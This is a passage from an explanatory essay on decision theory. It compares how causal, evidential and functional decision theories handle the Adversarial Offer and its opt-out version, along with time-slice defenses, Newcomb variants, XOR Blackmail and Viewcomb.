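| | Seller probably predicted box 1 | Seller probably predicted box 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under each function, one of the boxes is worth buying, as the proof requires. But it is a different box under each, so he declines. He also refuses to pay the opt-out fee, because he knows he will decline on Tuesday.

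In Newcomb's problem, the rule still recommends taking both boxes. If the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing ranges from 10% to 90%, the lowest expected payoff is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every state, so its expected payoff is $1,000 higher under every credence function, including the least favorable one.

The rule protects the buyer only if his credences are imprecise enough. If his probability that each box is full ranges from 45% to 55%, the worst case for buying one is 0.45 × $3 − $1 = $0.35, so he buys. If the range goes down to 30%, he declines when full boxes hold $3, but the seller can raise the prize to $3.80. The worst case is then 0.30 × $3.80 − $1 = $0.14, so he buys, and she still gains 5 cents per sale on average. If the seller is right 75% of the time, he is safe against every prize that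 is profitable for her only if the range for each box extends down to 25%. An evidential buyer uses 25% as his probability, because it is the chance that a box is full given that he buys it.

He must also keep this range once he has decided to decline. If he treats his decision as evidence, the worst case for buying a box rises to at least $1.25, as it does for any causal buyer who is sure of declining, and he again wants to buy. The worst-case rule is therefore hard to combine with deliberational versions of CDT, which require him to use this evidence.

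If the buyer has a coin whose result the seller can't predict, and she doesn't penalize him for using it, the rule recommends tossing it to choose a box. At least one box holds money, so the toss is worth at least 50 cents under every credence function. For the same reason, the rule tells the man in Dicing with Death to pay a small fee for such a coin, and ordinary CDT never recommends paying it.

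### Risk aversion with a single credence function

Solomon shows that a causal agent can also be cautious with precise credences. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. A risk-averse agent weights each improvement by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. In the Frustrater, if this agent has a credence of 50% that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% for each box, a box is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25. The agent therefore takes the $40, and in Two Rooms it enters Room 2.

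This works less well in the Adversarial Offer. If q is the buyer's credence that a box is full, squaring makes the box worth 3q² − 1 dollars. At 50% that is −$0.25, so he declines. But as he becomes confident of declining, q rises toward 87.5%, under the earlier assumptions about the seller's errors, and the box's value rises toward about $1.30. Deliberation balances when q is about 58%, with the buyer about 40% confident of buying each box and only 21% confident of declining. In the Frustrater, with a 90% reliable predictor, Solomon's deliberating agent ends up about 85% confident of taking the envelope.

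### What the worst-case rule gives up

An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of credence functions does not maximize expected utility for a single credence function, and neither does Buchak's risk-averse agent. Causal theorists who adopt either approach give up part of the standard theory that Dutch books and money pumps were first used to defend.

In particular, they give up the rule that an agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, where one pays if a claim is true and the other if it is false. The two boxes are roughly such a pair, since if one is empty, the other is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who argues that agents with imprecise credences should reject this rule and that doing so helps them avoid Dutch books, though of a very different type.

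Adam Elga argues that there is no acceptable account of how imprecise credences should guide action. His argument uses a series of bets on a single proposition, as the forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* explains. A similar problem arises without a predictor. Suppose a stranger has put $3 in one of two boxes and offers them for sale one after the other at $1 each. Buying both guarantees a profit of $1. If an agent's probability that the money is in the first box ranges from 25% to 75%, each box on its own has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25 after subtracting its price. An agent that judges each offer separately by this value refuses both and misses the guaranteed dollar, whereas an agent with precise credences would buy at least one box.

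The agent can avoid this by evaluating whole plans, since buying both boxes is worth $1 under every function. But then it buys the second box to secure the profit if it bought the first, and turns the second down if it turned down the first, even though the price and the chance of finding the money are the same in both cases.

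## Whether being exploitable is a defect of rationality

Most of these repairs to CDT either leave a predictable buyer losing money or give up part of standard expected utility theory. A causal theorist may prefer to leave CDT as it is and deny that the losses count against it. The argument to be answered has three premises:

1. An agent that follows CDT sometimes knowingly accepts a loss.
2. The agent could have declined at no cost.
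3. A rational agent would have declined.

If all three are true, following CDT is sometimes irrational, so CDT is wrong.

The first premise is easiest to defend in the opt-out case, where the buyer pays 20 cents on Monday knowing that he will end up 20 cents poorer. In the original Adversarial Offer, he knows that he will regret his purchase, but he is not accepting a loss by his own causal calculation.

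The premise also depends on the version of CDT. Schwarz's version never permits Tuesday's purchase, though it might not recommend declining either.

### Unequal opportunities

Causal theorists usually attribute a two-boxer's poor results to poor opportunities. Wells supports this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 and Green usually makes $1,000, but only Blue chooses badly, by leaving $1,000 behind each time. Evidential theorists agree, because agents who know their own eye color learn nothing about the opaque box from their choice.

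Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Rewarding agents for having this property is like rewarding them for having blue eyes. One-boxers get rich because the predictor gives them more to choose from, so their wealth is not evidence that they choose well. Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is not evidence for their theory.

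Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a conversation about Newcomb's problem between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe recalls an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Another player, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in the left box, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. He ended that game richer than Erica, whose left box was empty, yet Erica agrees that he chose badly. She replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one. Chloe answers that their results are comparable only if both find the million in the box equally often. Each has a standard of fair comparison that supports her own choice. *Riches and Rationality* defends the view, which David Lewis also held, that comparing agents' riches does not resolve the debate about CDT.

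Average results can also depend on payoffs that are irrelevant to the disputed choice. In a game that Weatherson describes, an agent sees how a coin landed and sends one of two signals. A demon that has foreseen the agent's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. EDT and Gallow's version of CDT recommend the same signal after heads but different signals after tails. Agents who follow Gallow's theory average 127 units of utility. Evidential agents average 42, because their signals reveal the coin's result and they miss a prize of 400 for fooling the demon after heads. If that prize were below 60, evidential agents would do better on average, even though the payoffs after tails, where the theories disagree, would be the same.

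Wells nevertheless accepts that riches are evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Watson takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Dudley pays $3,000 for it and loses $2,000 on average. Dudley cannot blame the contents of the box for doing worse, because both men face the same odds.

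The buyer in the opt-out case also cannot blame his loss on the seller's prediction. He loses 20 cents if he pays on Monday and breaks even if he declines both offers, but he opens no box either way.

Unequal opportunity is a much weaker excuse for the buyer in the original offer than for the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. A person who buys a box does tend to face worse boxes than a person who declines, because the seller usually fills only one box for a buyer and both for someone who declines. But the person who declines gets nothing from those boxes, and the buyer could have kept his dollar whatever his box contained. At least one box is also full whatever the seller predicted, so everyone who faces the offer has an option that would gain $2. In Newcomb's problem, the most an agent can get is $1,001,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing, but only $1,000 if the predictor expected two-boxing.

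### Missing a reward and volunteering a loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish between missing a reward and losing money voluntarily. Paying agents to use a rival theory can make any theory miss a reward, but it cannot make an agent lose money voluntarily. If a sponsor pays $100 to everyone who follows EDT, causal agents are no poorer than before. If the sponsor fines causal agents instead, their loss is not voluntary because they cannot walk away. We can therefore reasonably expect a theory to avoid voluntary losses, even though it cannot always earn the most.

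In a single choice, however, both theories meet this standard by their own measures, because if walking away is worth nothing, neither recommends an option to which it assigns a negative value. The causal buyer in the original offer fails only by the evidential measure, which is the average result for people who buy. In the opt-out case, paying loses 20 cents by both measures.

Some missed rewards are also hard to excuse. In *Frustration and Delay*, one of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other contains nothing. An agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. The organizers used a brain scan to predict which box the agent will eventually take, and put the million in the other.

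The causal agent values taking at least one of the boxes now at $500,000 or more. But it treats a choice it would make in five minutes as evidence about the prediction, so it expects the box it would take then to be empty. If the scan is 99% reliable, the agent values waiting at about $11,000, including the free $1,000. It therefore takes a box immediately and will probably get nothing.

The agent paid nothing, so it only missed a reward. But unequal opportunities do not explain why it missed the reward, because it could have had the $1,000 and then taken the same box. The opportunity reply fails whenever the agent could have done better in its own circumstances, whether it suffered a loss or missed a reward.

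### The money left in the boxes

A causal theorist can also criticize the person who declines the Adversarial Offer. Both boxes were probably full, in which case he could have gained $2 by buying either one. If it is irrational to knowingly do worse than one could have, he seems irrational too.

But a buyer whose box is empty also misses the $2 gain, and he loses $1. At least one box is always full, so the best available result is a gain of $2. The table shows how far each person falls short of that.

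| | Seller predicts correctly (75%) | Seller predicts wrongly (25%) | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a box | $3 | $0 | $2.25 |
| Buys neither | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

The person who declines falls short by 25 cents less on average, which is exactly the buyer's average loss.

A causal theorist may object that this table relies on hindsight and that each person should be judged by what he could expect from a particular alternative. Chloe makes this kind of comparison in Gallow's dialogue. She considers the boxes that a two-boxer can expect to face in the long run, and finds that one-boxing would always earn $1,000 less with those same boxes. She concludes that the mark of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it ends up with.

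By this standard, declining is also open to criticism, because a person who declines could have expected to do better by buying a box. But the criticism applies about equally to a person who buys one box, who could have expected to do better by a similar amount with the other.

If missed gains are a reason not to decline, larger missed gains should be a stronger reason. Borchert and Spencer test this idea by doubling the total money in the boxes in the Frustrater from $100 to $200, while leaving $40 in the envelope. They assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. In both versions, an agent who takes a box gets nothing, $40 less than the envelope holds. An agent who takes the envelope leaves $50 in each box in the original version and $100 in the doubled one, so the missed gain rises from $10 to $60.

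Gallow's theory compares these shortfalls, so it recommends the envelope in the original version and a box in the doubled one. Borchert and Spencer find the envelope just as attractive in both, because the predictor is equally able to frustrate anyone who takes a box. Their argument appeals to an intuition that causal theorists who would take a box in the original Frustrater will not share.

Another difference from the buyer's loss is that the missed $2 gives nobody a reason to make the offer, because the seller earns nothing from a person who declines. If he decided to start collecting the $2, she would usually foresee this and leave the box he chose empty.

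### Conflicts between earlier and later selves

In the opt-out case, the buyer could have kept his money by declining on both days, but on Monday he cannot make Tuesday's choice. Some philosophers therefore treat an agent at different times as a series of separate decision-makers, called time-slices. Each slice may choose rationally even though their choices together lead to a loss.

Spencer uses this idea to excuse the sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance, where an agent takes one box or both and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable and the agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. In each cell, the first number is the sequence's value to the earlier slice and the second is its value to the later slice.

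| | Later slice bets she was right | Later slice bets she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier slice takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier slice takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier slice does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet the later slice makes, since −$15 is better than −$25 and $35 is better than $25. The later slice does better by betting that the predictor was right, whichever boxes the earlier slice took. So they end up with −$15 each, although they could have had $25 each. The table has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Spencer considers both of the agent's choices rational.

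The two slices assign different values because only the later one treats the choice of boxes as evidence about the prediction. If the earlier slice did so too, as in EDT, the slices would assign the same values, and both would favor taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, for $55. Someone who accepts the causal values for the first choice can therefore use the table to explain the loss, but the table gives an evidential theorist no reason to accept those values.

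Gallow similarly defends the agent who repeatedly pays $60 to switch boxes in Utility Cycle, comparing the loss to a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder gains by grazing another animal on shared land, but together the herders ruin it. Likewise, a series of rational choices can lead an agent to predictable ruin if it cannot bind its future selves. Gallow adds that evidential agents predictably lose out in other sequences, including one that Wells devised.

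Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons cannot arise among herders who care only about the total good of their community, since they would keep their extra animals off the land. In Utility Cycle, the agent at both stages cares only about its total payoff, so its time slices have no competing interests. Schwarz instead attributes the loss to a setup that favors evidential agents, as in Newcomb's problem.

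Slices with a common aim can still work against each other if they have different beliefs, as they do in Ahmed's Insurance. But this does not explain the payment in the opt-out case. The seller did not try to predict Monday's answer, so the buyer learns nothing about the boxes by declining to pay. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted box 1 or box 2. By Spencer's method, both slices then assign these values:

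- Decline on Monday and buy either box on Tuesday: $0.50
- Decline both offers: $0
- Pay on Monday: −$0.20

Both of the buyer's time slices rank paying last, yet he pays. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. Spencer finds the same pattern in his own Two Rooms case and concludes that the time-slice defense fails there.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the opt-out case has no event, like the brain scan in Newcomb's problem, that would justify the change of perspective between Monday and Tuesday. A causal theorist could reply that the arrival of Tuesday is such an event, because the buyer then gains control over what he buys. But he gains no influence over what is in the boxes and no information about it. It is hard to see why control over the purchase alone should make a box he expected to be empty seem worth buying.

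Gallow also mentions the possibility that rationality requires agents to form the best plan at the outset and keep to it. Causal and evidential theorists are equally free to accept or reject it. A buyer who accepted it would do no better than under policy-CDT, which spares him the fee but not the average loss of 25 cents.

### Whether a rational agent would decline

Spencer holds that even a perfectly rational agent can be exploitable, and rejects CDT only because it conflicts with the Guaranteed Principle. He explains the conflict by arguing that a rational agent never needs to protect itself from its own later choices. A causal agent protects itself in this way when it stays out of Room 2, as does the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday. A critic could therefore improve the third premise by allowing that rational agents sometimes suffer avoidable losses, but insisting that they never pay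 to prevent their own later rational choices when they will learn nothing in the meantime. This premise would make the buyer's payment irrational, but not the choices in Ahmed's Insurance, where the agent's first choice gives it new evidence.

Some causal theorists might instead say that decision theory isn't meant for such cases, so doing badly in them doesn't count against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to find this attractive, because the Adversarial Offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage. They add that if CDT doesn't apply here, people will still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, such as computer programs.

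Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but say the same of the opt-out version only "to some extent". The original offer involves a single choice, so a causal theorist cannot blame the loss on a conflict between the agent's time-slices. They can still insist that the causal expectation is the right guide, but must then defend buying a box that both parties expect to be empty once the buyer has chosen it.

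Dismissing exploitability altogether would also weaken the case for expected utility theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for maximizing expected utility and then refuse to accept what else they imply. Gallow concedes that causal theorists who like diachronic Dutch book arguments will have to formulate them much more carefully.

Causal theorists who blame the loss on the agent's separate time-slices can still accept arguments in which a bookmaker offers every bet at once, such as the standard Dutch book argument for the probability axioms. But in Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences, the agent makes a series of choices and pays at the start because it foresees what it will choose later. A causal theorist who excuses the buyer's payment on Monday needs some other reason to call the agent with cyclic preferences irrational.

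## How functional decision theory declines the offer

Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids the buyer's losses, at least when the seller makes his prediction by running the buyer's decision procedure. Like CDT, FDT asks what would happen if the agent chose differently, but the two theories disagree about what else would then be different.

### The procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and observations as input and returns an act. More than one thing can compute the same function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both show 7336, even if neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines a different sum has to imagine both displays changing.

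Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causation, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. It excludes coincidence, as when calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, because the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one had been green.

An agent that follows FDT decides in four steps:

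1. It includes in its model of the world a variable for the output of its decision function, given its present beliefs and observations.
2. It sets this variable to one of the available acts.
3. It changes everything that depends on the variable to match, including its own act and the result of any other process that computes the function. It holds everything else fixed.
4. It calculates the expected utility of the resulting scenario, does the same for the other acts, and chooses the output with the highest value.

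The three theories therefore maximize different quantities:

- EDT: E(utility | act = a)
- CDT: E(utility | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(utility | do(output = a))

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a value and updates only what depends on that variable. CDT applies it to the agent's physical act, and FDT applies it to the function's output. EDT doesn't use it, so it keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world.

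### A seller who runs the buyer's procedure

Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer has a copy of the buyer's decision procedure. Half the time she runs it and predicts whatever it returns. The rest of the time she tosses a coin to pick one of the two boxes as her prediction. If the buyer buys a box, she is right whenever she ran the procedure and in half of the other cases, so her accuracy is 75%.

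| Output of the procedure | She predicts box 1 | She predicts box 2 | She predicts neither | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | −$0.25 |
| Buy neither | 25% | 25% | 50% | $0 |

Under FDT, the buyer compares the rows of this table. If his procedure returned "box 1", that box would hold $3 only if the seller had guessed box 2, so buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he declines. When a buyer declines, this seller's prediction is right only half the time, whereas the original offer specified 75% accuracy for every choice. She could meet that condition by running the procedure 62.5% of the time and otherwise guessing evenly among all three predictions. Buying would still be worth −$0.25.

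A causal buyer facing the same seller would still buy a box. He values box 1 partly because he counts cases where he buys it even though the seller's computer, running the same procedure he uses, returned "box 2". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

FDT does not tell the buyer to refuse every seller who can predict him. If she runs his procedure with probability s and otherwise guesses between the boxes, the box he buys is full with probability (1 − s)/2, and buying it is worth:

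3(1 − s)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − 1.5s dollars

This is positive when s is below one third. If s is 20%, for example, he buys a box and gains 20 cents on average. When s is above one third, he declines because the seller would profit from a sale.

His decision to decline is also stable, even though his confidence that he will decline makes him think each box is probably full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection about Newcomb's problem, where an agent sure of taking one box might seem to have reason to take both. They reply that an FDT agent considers a different act by imagining that its function returned something else. When the buyer considers buying box 1, he therefore imagines that the seller's copy also returned "box 1", in which case box 1 would probably be empty. So he has no reason to buy a box, even if he is sure that the boxes are worth more than they cost.

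### Refusing the opt-out fee

In the opt-out version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer observes different things on the two days, so his function receives a different input on each. On Monday he varies only Monday's output. He can work out that on Tuesday he will compare the same three rows and decline to buy. Refusing to pay on Monday is therefore worth $0 and paying is worth −$0.20, so he refuses.

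Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and this version gives the same answer. The table compares it with policy-CDT, assuming the causal buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box.

| Policy | Value under policy-CDT | Value under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy box 1 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
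| Refuse, then buy box 2 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse, then buy neither | $0 | $0 |

As before, policy-CDT avoids the fee but still buys a box. Under FDT, the copy of the buyer's procedure that the seller runs on Sunday returns whatever the buyer's policy specifies for Tuesday, so it doesn't matter when he makes the plan or whether someone offered him a peppermint on Saturday.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT advises an agent to stop following it in problems where the prediction has not yet been made, but to keep following it where the prediction already exists. The causal buyer who pays on Monday to keep himself from choosing on Tuesday is in a similar position. An FDT agent has no reason to buy this protection if the prediction depends on its decision function.

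### A seller who uses statistics

Now suppose the seller bases her predictions on a trait, such as a gene, instead of a copy or model of the buyer's procedure. The trait divides customers into two groups of equal size. In the first, 75% of customers buy box 1 and the rest buy box 2. In the second, the figures are reversed. She tests each customer for the trait and predicts the more common choice in his group. The buyer knows all this except which group he is in.

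Her accuracy is again 75%, and an evidential buyer again declines, because if he buys box 1, he is probably in the first group and the box is probably empty. But if nothing in her forecast depends on his function, an FDT buyer must hold the forecast fixed. He thinks each box is 50% likely to be full whatever his function returns, so he expects to gain $0.50 from either box and buys one. The causal proof now applies to him as well. If the statistics hold for him, he loses 25 cents on average.

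This follows from how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking lesion. In their formal version, the lesion determines which of two functions an agent runs, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who don't. Changing the output of either function doesn't change the probability of having the lesion, so the agent smokes. Similarly, changing the output of an agent's function doesn't change the probability of having a gene that makes people favor box 1.

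The two versions of FDT now respond differently to the opt-out fee. An agent that chooses one act at a time expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. An agent that chooses a policy values buying a box at $0.50, so it refuses to pay and loses 25 cents on average.

The seller's statistics may not hold for FDT buyers, however. The two boxes look equally good to them, so something outside the calculation has to break the tie. If the gene breaks it, the seller profits. If every FDT buyer breaks ties by taking box 1, whichever group they are in, the gene test is right about them only half the time. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the smoking lesion. In a population of evidential agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion, and an agent who believed in the correlation would be mistaken.

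The seller could solve this problem by checking which box earlier FDT buyers took. But then her forecast may no longer be independent of the function.

### Whether earlier customers count

Neal raises this issue for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor can do better than chance by sorting people into categories. If FDT recommends taking both boxes against such a predictor, its followers usually miss the million just as causal agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares would then lose a major argument for their theory, that it succeeds where CDT and EDT fail. If FDT recommends taking one box, the reason must be that the predictor learned from earlier participants, who had decision functions too. The agent would have to imagine their past choices changing along with its own. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and leaves the question open. Neal thinks taking both boxes is right in this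 case, so recommending it is a problem only for defenders of FDT.

Some of what Yudkowsky and Soares write supports the second answer. They accept that two species on different planets could independently adopt the same decision theory, and that their choices would then be related as the two calculators are. An earlier customer who computed exactly the buyer's function should therefore count as much as a copy on the seller's computer.

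How much this matters depends on how many such customers there were and how the seller uses her records. Suppose she picks one earlier customer at random and predicts that the buyer will do the same. Let f be the share of earlier customers who ran his procedure, with the rest evenly split between the boxes. Buying a box is then worth 0.5 − 1.5f dollars, the same formula as for the seller who sometimes runs a copy. He declines if f is 50%, since buying is worth −$0.25, but buys if f is 10%, since buying is then worth $0.35. If she instead predicts that he will do what most customers did, even a small group that shares his procedure could determine what the majority did, and he would then expect to lose his whole dollar on either box.

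The value of f is hard to estimate for real people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function's input includes everything in the agent's model of the world, and no two people have exactly the same beliefs. A strict reading therefore makes f close to zero for human customers, though it could be high for copies of a computer program. A looser reading would count people who reason in similar ways, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how similar they must be.

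Treating other people's past decisions as varying with one's own also has strange results in other cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that. A defender of FDT who wants the buyer to treat earlier customers' choices as varying with his own has to explain why the son should not treat his father's choice the same way.

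### The undefined dependence

Schwarz's more basic objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out what would happen if a function returned a different output. If the buyer's decision function returns "buy neither" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics. To evaluate buying box 1, the buyer has to suppose that the function returns "buy box 1" for that same input, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159. Schwarz knows of no good account of such suppositions and lists several difficulties.

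In ordinary mathematical reasoning, any statement follows from a contradiction. If the buyer reasoned this way, he could conclude that if his function returned "box 1", box 1 would be empty, and also that it would be full.

The probabilities he uses under the supposition would not obey the usual axioms either, because he presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, and arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. This does not by itself expose him to a Dutch book, because Yudkowsky and Soares regard these imagined scenarios as tools for comparing acts, not as beliefs on which the agent would bet. But they also claim that James Joyce's proof, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic principles, applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the proof requires probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition.

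Schwarz also asks whether an agent may imagine a different output for one problem while holding its outputs for other problems fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The opt-out calculation assumed that Monday's output could change while Tuesday's stayed the same. The question of earlier customers similarly depends on whether they faced the buyer's problem or only one like it.

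Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their formula takes as given a graph of what depends on the decision function, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people can think about how others' predictions of them would change if they acted differently.

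Schwarz suggests supposing something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who buys box 1". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar change, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that the agent would still have to imagine every predictor of its actual function forecasting the new function's choices, which requires the same kind of reasoning as before.

The gap matters little when the seller runs an exact copy of the procedure, because the description of the case already specifies what depends on what. A seller who has only a rough mental picture of how the buyer thinks is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. But the buyer cannot infer from her accuracy alone how much of it comes from modeling his reasoning and how much from traits that merely correlate with his choice. Unlike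 EDT, FDT needs this information to decide whether he should buy.

### Other theories that decline

Many of CDT's rivals decline the Adversarial Offer, which was aimed at CDT. A theory declines if it gives a box only a 25% chance of being full when the buyer chooses it. EDT does this, FDT does if the prediction depends on the buyer's decision function, Kment's theory does for a convinced determinist, and policy-CDT does for a plan that begins before the prediction. All four also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem under the corresponding conditions.

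The table compares the three main theories. It assumes that the causal buyer knows he is not himself a simulation on the seller's computer.

| Theory | Seller often runs his procedure | Seller uses traits or past sales |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Buys | Buys |
| EDT | Declines | Declines |
| FDT, if earlier customers' choices don't depend on his function | Declines | Buys |
| FDT, if enough of those choices do | Declines | Declines |

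If losing money to the seller counts against a theory, the offer supports EDT at least as strongly as FDT. An evidential buyer declines whenever he believes that the seller's 75% accuracy applies to him, however she achieves it. An FDT buyer may lose money to a seller who bases her predictions on traits. FDT's defenders could reply that he is right to ignore a mere correlation, as the smoker is in the smoking lesion problem, but causal theorists say the same about the original offer. The reply therefore weakens the FDT supporters' argument that CDT is flawed because it loses money.

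The case for FDT over EDT therefore has to come from other problems, such as blackmail cases in which EDT agents pay and FDT agents refuse. Another is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor, who is 99% reliable, puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its function returned each act in response to seeing both boxes full. It leaves the $1,000 behind because returning "one box" is worth about $990,000, while returning "both boxes" is worth only about $11,000, since the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left out the million.

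Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a success that functional decision theory takes only one box even when the million is visible, because agents who choose this way usually find the million. Schwarz replies that anyone who already sees the million does better by taking both boxes. This disagreement does not arise in the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer can't see inside the boxes before choosing.

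## Schemes that take money from evidential and functional agents

Evidential agents decline the Adversarial Offer at least as reliably as functional agents do, so defenders of FDT need other cases to show that their theory is better than EDT. They have found some in which an evidential agent pays money and gets nothing in return. Critics of FDT have responded with cases in which a functional agent knowingly accepts a loss.

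### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It has heard rumors about the head of a company it invests in, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its choices perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

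- There is a scandal.
- The agent would pay on receiving the message.

The message explains this rule. Later writers call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying means there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal, which has either already happened or not. In both cases, refusing would leave the agent $100 million richer than paying.

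The researcher foresees that an evidential agent will pay, so she sends it the message whenever there is no scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

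A causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on the scandal. A functional agent refuses because it compares the rows of this table.

Soares and Fallenstein chose this case partly because the usual defense of EDT in the smoking lesion problem doesn't work here. The researcher responds to the choice itself, so the agent has no craving to notice before choosing.

An evidential theorist could point out that among agents who receive the message, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million. But this comparison depends on whom the researcher writes to, because she contacts refusers only when there is a scandal. Before any message arrived, the agent itself would spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. Demski's defense of EDT allows for this kind of inconsistency, because the agent's fortunes depend on what it would do if a message came.

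The researcher knows about the scandal and the agent does not, which breaks Gustafsson's rule for a fair money pump. But the agent doesn't need her knowledge to keep its money, because refusing leaves it $100 million better off whatever the truth about the scandal.

She doesn't have to be a perfect predictor either. Suppose her prediction is equally likely to be right whether the agent would pay or refuse. The table shows the most an evidential agent would pay after receiving the message.

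| Researcher's accuracy | Chance of a scandal if the agent refuses | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Nothing |
| 60% | 0.6% | $0.5 million |
| 90% | 3.5% | $5.2 million |
| 99% | 28% | $42.7 million |
| 99.9% | 80% | $120.1 million |
| 100% | 100% | $150 million |

She must be right about 99.8% of the time to get the full $100 million. But like the seller in the Adversarial Offer, she can profit from any accuracy above chance by changing her price.

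### Paying not to look

Evidential agents will also pay to avoid free information. In Viewcomb, a case from Wells, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can either look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecast only whether the agent would take one box or two.

A causal agent looks and takes both boxes, as it would have done without looking. An evidential agent knows that it too will take both if it looks, because its choice gives it no further evidence about contents it can already see. With a 90% reliable predictor, it expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000, minus the fee, if it does not, so it will pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. This conflicts with a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free evidence is always worth gathering before a decision.

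Although the payment is strange, Wells does not think Viewcomb shows that evidential agents do badly. If the fee is small, they still average almost $900,000, while causal agents average $101,000. Agents who looked and then took one box whatever they saw would be the richest. Wells calls this policy insane, since an agent that sees an empty box and takes only that box leaves with nothing. Yet functional agents do something similar when they see a million dollars in a transparent box and leave the extra $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its followers never assign negative value to information.

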